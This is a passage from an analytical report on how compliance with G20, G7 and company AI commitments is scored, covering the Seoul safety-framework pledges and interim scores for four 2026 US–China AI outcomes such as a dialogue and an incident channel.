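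China scored 77 percent on the Rio commitments, and the United States scored 27 percent, the lowest of any member. Biden accepted the Rio declaration, but Trump was president for most of the period the analysts examined. A change of government can therefore undo a promise that looked firm when leaders made it.

The G20 Research Group did not expect much from the Johannesburg declaration. It judged most of the 195 commitments weak because they largely promised to continue existing work. Very few required anyone to monitor or report on progress. The group usually publishes its final scores just before the next summit, so those for Johannesburg should appear around the time of the Miami meeting.

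### Why one AI promise scored 100 percent

In New Delhi in 2023, G20 leaders promised to promote international cooperation on AI and hold further discussions on its governance. The *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024) gave full marks to every member it assessed. To earn them, a government needed only to cooperate on AI in some way and take part in some discussion of international rules. The evidence for Argentina included a seminar on AI and web accessibility, and the American-drafted UN resolution of March 2024, for which other members could claim the same credit.

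The *2021 G20 Rome Summit Final Compliance Report* (Dawe, Dobson and Ignatov, 2022) set a harder test for the 2021 Rome promise to advance the G20 AI Principles. It required "strong actions", such as spending money or changing a law, and gave no credit for merely joining discussions. For full marks, a government had to act in five areas: research, digital infrastructure and data, a supportive policy environment, skills, and international cooperation. Some of its measures also had to help small firms or start-ups.

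Those five areas come from the recommendations to governments that accompany the G20 principles, not from the principle on "robustness, security and safety", and none of them is safety. The United States and China both got +1 for Rome, but a government could have earned that score without testing any models for danger.

The G7 results have a similar limit. *G7 France*, a volume prepared for the group's 2026 summit in Évian, reports average compliance of 74 percent with 22 commitments on digital technology, AI and quantum computing. It puts compliance with the six most recent at 83 percent by December 2025. One 2025 commitment, on AI for small and medium-sized firms, scored 75 percent. Governments seem fairly good at keeping promises to promote AI, but these scores are weak evidence that they would keep promises to restrain it.

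### What a compliance score cannot show

Above all, a score cannot show whether a government would have acted anyway. The Toronto manual does not require proof that the summit caused the action, so a government can get credit for fulfilling a promise by chance. A government that had already done everything the promise required can get full marks for not reversing course.

Suppose the leaders in Miami promise to help banks repair software flaws that frontier models have found. The US Treasury was already doing this in the spring of 2026. The United States could then score +1 just by continuing, even though the summit had changed nothing. Action by US states can count too, so a Californian safety law might raise the American score even if the president opposed it.

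Commitments that are easy to meet also push scores up. The highest-scoring Rio commitment, at 93 percent, was to "support" reliable and diversified supply chains for the energy transition, including critical minerals. China got full marks for it even though it had paused some rare earth exports during the period being scored.

Kirton tried to correct for this by separating ambitious commitments from unambitious ones. For the G7's 2025 summit, the manual reports average compliance of 78 percent for the ambitious commitments and only 35 percent for the rest, and calls the result perhaps paradoxical. But Kirton's formula had already halved the unambitious commitments' scores. The overall average was 75 percent, so their average before halving must have been about 70. The remaining gap is small and could easily reflect which commitments governments chose to word strongly.

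Secrecy can also make AI commitments hard to score. Analysts give −1 if they search thoroughly and find no evidence of compliance. That is reasonable for a promise to publish a budget, but a working incident channel might carry only confidential messages and look like a failure from outside. Governments could avoid this by publishing the dates of test messages without revealing the contents of real warnings.

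Tracing how a government made a decision would give better evidence. An official might cite the summit when asking for money, or a ministry might drop an objection after its president accepted a text. Researchers could also compare governments that made a promise with similar governments that did not, though those that made it may have been more willing to act from the start.

### Whether companies kept their Seoul pledges

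The companies' pledges of May 2024 are easier to check, because each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. Sixteen companies signed at first, and four more joined later. In March 2025, METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, found that twelve of the twenty had published frameworks. China's Zhipu AI was not among the twelve.

Three of the twelve companies published their first frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the pledge can't be credited with those. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023, and Google DeepMind did so a few days before the summit. Of the nine that came afterwards, several, including Meta's and Amazon's, appeared in the days around the Paris meeting, which suggests that the deadline prompted at least some companies to finish. xAI had published only a draft by the deadline.

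The twelve frameworks were of poor quality. In late 2025, researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI scored them against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best practices of all the others would have scored only 52 percent. Most companies had neither said in numbers how much risk they would accept nor clearly defined the AI capabilities that would make them pause development.

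Those omissions matter because the companies also promised at Seoul to hold back models that exceed their risk thresholds, and an outsider cannot check that promise if the thresholds are vague. The date and the named actors helped to produce documents, but the companies still decided what went into them.

### Scoring four outcomes of 2026

The same methods can be applied to what Trump and Xi's governments announced or described between September and November. The author, not the Toronto group, assigned the scores in the last row, based on a reading of the public evidence up to early December. These scores are interim because the group normally allows about a year.

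| | Dialogue on AI | November session | Incident channel | Human role in military decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding verb | Yes | Yes | Yes, but only "agreed" | Only in Bessent's account |
| Named actor | The two countries, no officials | The two countries, no officials | The two countries, no agency | None |
| Date | Only for the next session | Yes | No | No |
| Money or staff | None announced | None announced | None announced | None announced |
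| Report back | No | No | No | No |
| Same wording | Nearly | No, "by" against "in" November | Yes, apart from "SI" and "AI" | No, one side only |
| **Score** | **0** | **−1** | **0** | **None** |

The dialogue scores 0. Both governments announced it and later praised it, China in late September and Bessent in his November speech, but the Toronto manual treats public reaffirmation as the weakest form of compliance. The only known session took place in New York before the presidents' announcement, and action taken before a commitment normally earns no credit if there is more to do. A second session would justify a score of +1.

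The November session gets −1 because the month ended without any public sign that officials had met. This score is the most likely to be wrong, because officials may have met privately or the White House may count the presidents' own conversation as the session.

**The incident channel also gets a generous 0.** Bessent confirmed the plan in November, but neither government has named an operator, published a threshold or announced a test. A secure line takes time to set up, and the two governments set no deadline. If nothing more is known by September 2027, the score should fall to −1.

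The understanding on military decisions gets no score, because a commitment has to be collective and only the American side has described this one. As a promise by the United States alone, it would score −1, because no American order or change in military rules is known to have followed.

The three scores average −0.33, or 33 percent. The Rio commitments averaged 70 percent, but governments had about a year to act on them, compared with only ten weeks for these. The blank rows in the table are more informative than the average because they show that neither government promised staff or a report for any of the four outcomes. Both governments could supply these without agreeing to any limit on AI.

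### Whether weak texts help

One defence of weak texts is that they prompt stronger decisions elsewhere. A diplomat quoted in allAfrica's *On Paper, It Was Africa's G20* called the G20 a "ginger group", meaning it pushes bodies such as the United Nations and the World Trade Organization to act. Weak texts can also bring officials into contact, as the small Financial Stability Forum did for a decade before G20 leaders replaced it with the Financial Stability Board.

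Critical minerals are a more recent example, since the Houston text resembled the voluntary framework from Johannesburg. The Seoul pledges on AI are a similar case. Signatories to the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agreed to produce safety frameworks much like those the companies had promised in Seoul. Europe might have asked for these frameworks anyway, but the companies could hardly argue that they were impossible to write after promising them.

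Making repeated commitments on a subject may also improve compliance. Kirton finds that G20 members comply best on macroeconomic policy, the subject on which they have made the most commitments. But they have also made hundreds of commitments on development and trade, where compliance is below average. Governments may make and keep so many commitments on economic growth because they want growth anyway.

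Critics fear that a weak text lets leaders move on after only appearing to deal with a problem. The 2009 subsidy promise supports this concern, since leaders were still reaffirming it after the "medium term" had passed. Weak texts are also easy to discard. allAfrica's *Has the AU Successfully Taken Africa's G20 Baton From South Africa* (2026) reports that the American presidency dropped almost all of South Africa's development agenda.

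A summit text can replace action only if someone would otherwise have acted. In September 2026 Trump opposed new limits on AI, and no stronger agreement with China is known to have been close, so the dialogue and the channel probably didn't replace any other action between the two governments. The risk is greater in domestic policy, where a politician could cite the channel as a reason not to require faster reports from developers.

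The weak texts that lasted usually had someone whose job was to continue the work. The FSB has a secretariat that reports to the G20 every year, and energy ministries deal with mineral supplies whether or not there is a summit. The 2024 US–China talks in Geneva had no working group and no date for a next meeting. The 2026 dialogue had a date for its next meeting, but the two governments appear to have let it pass, and they have not named anyone to set another.
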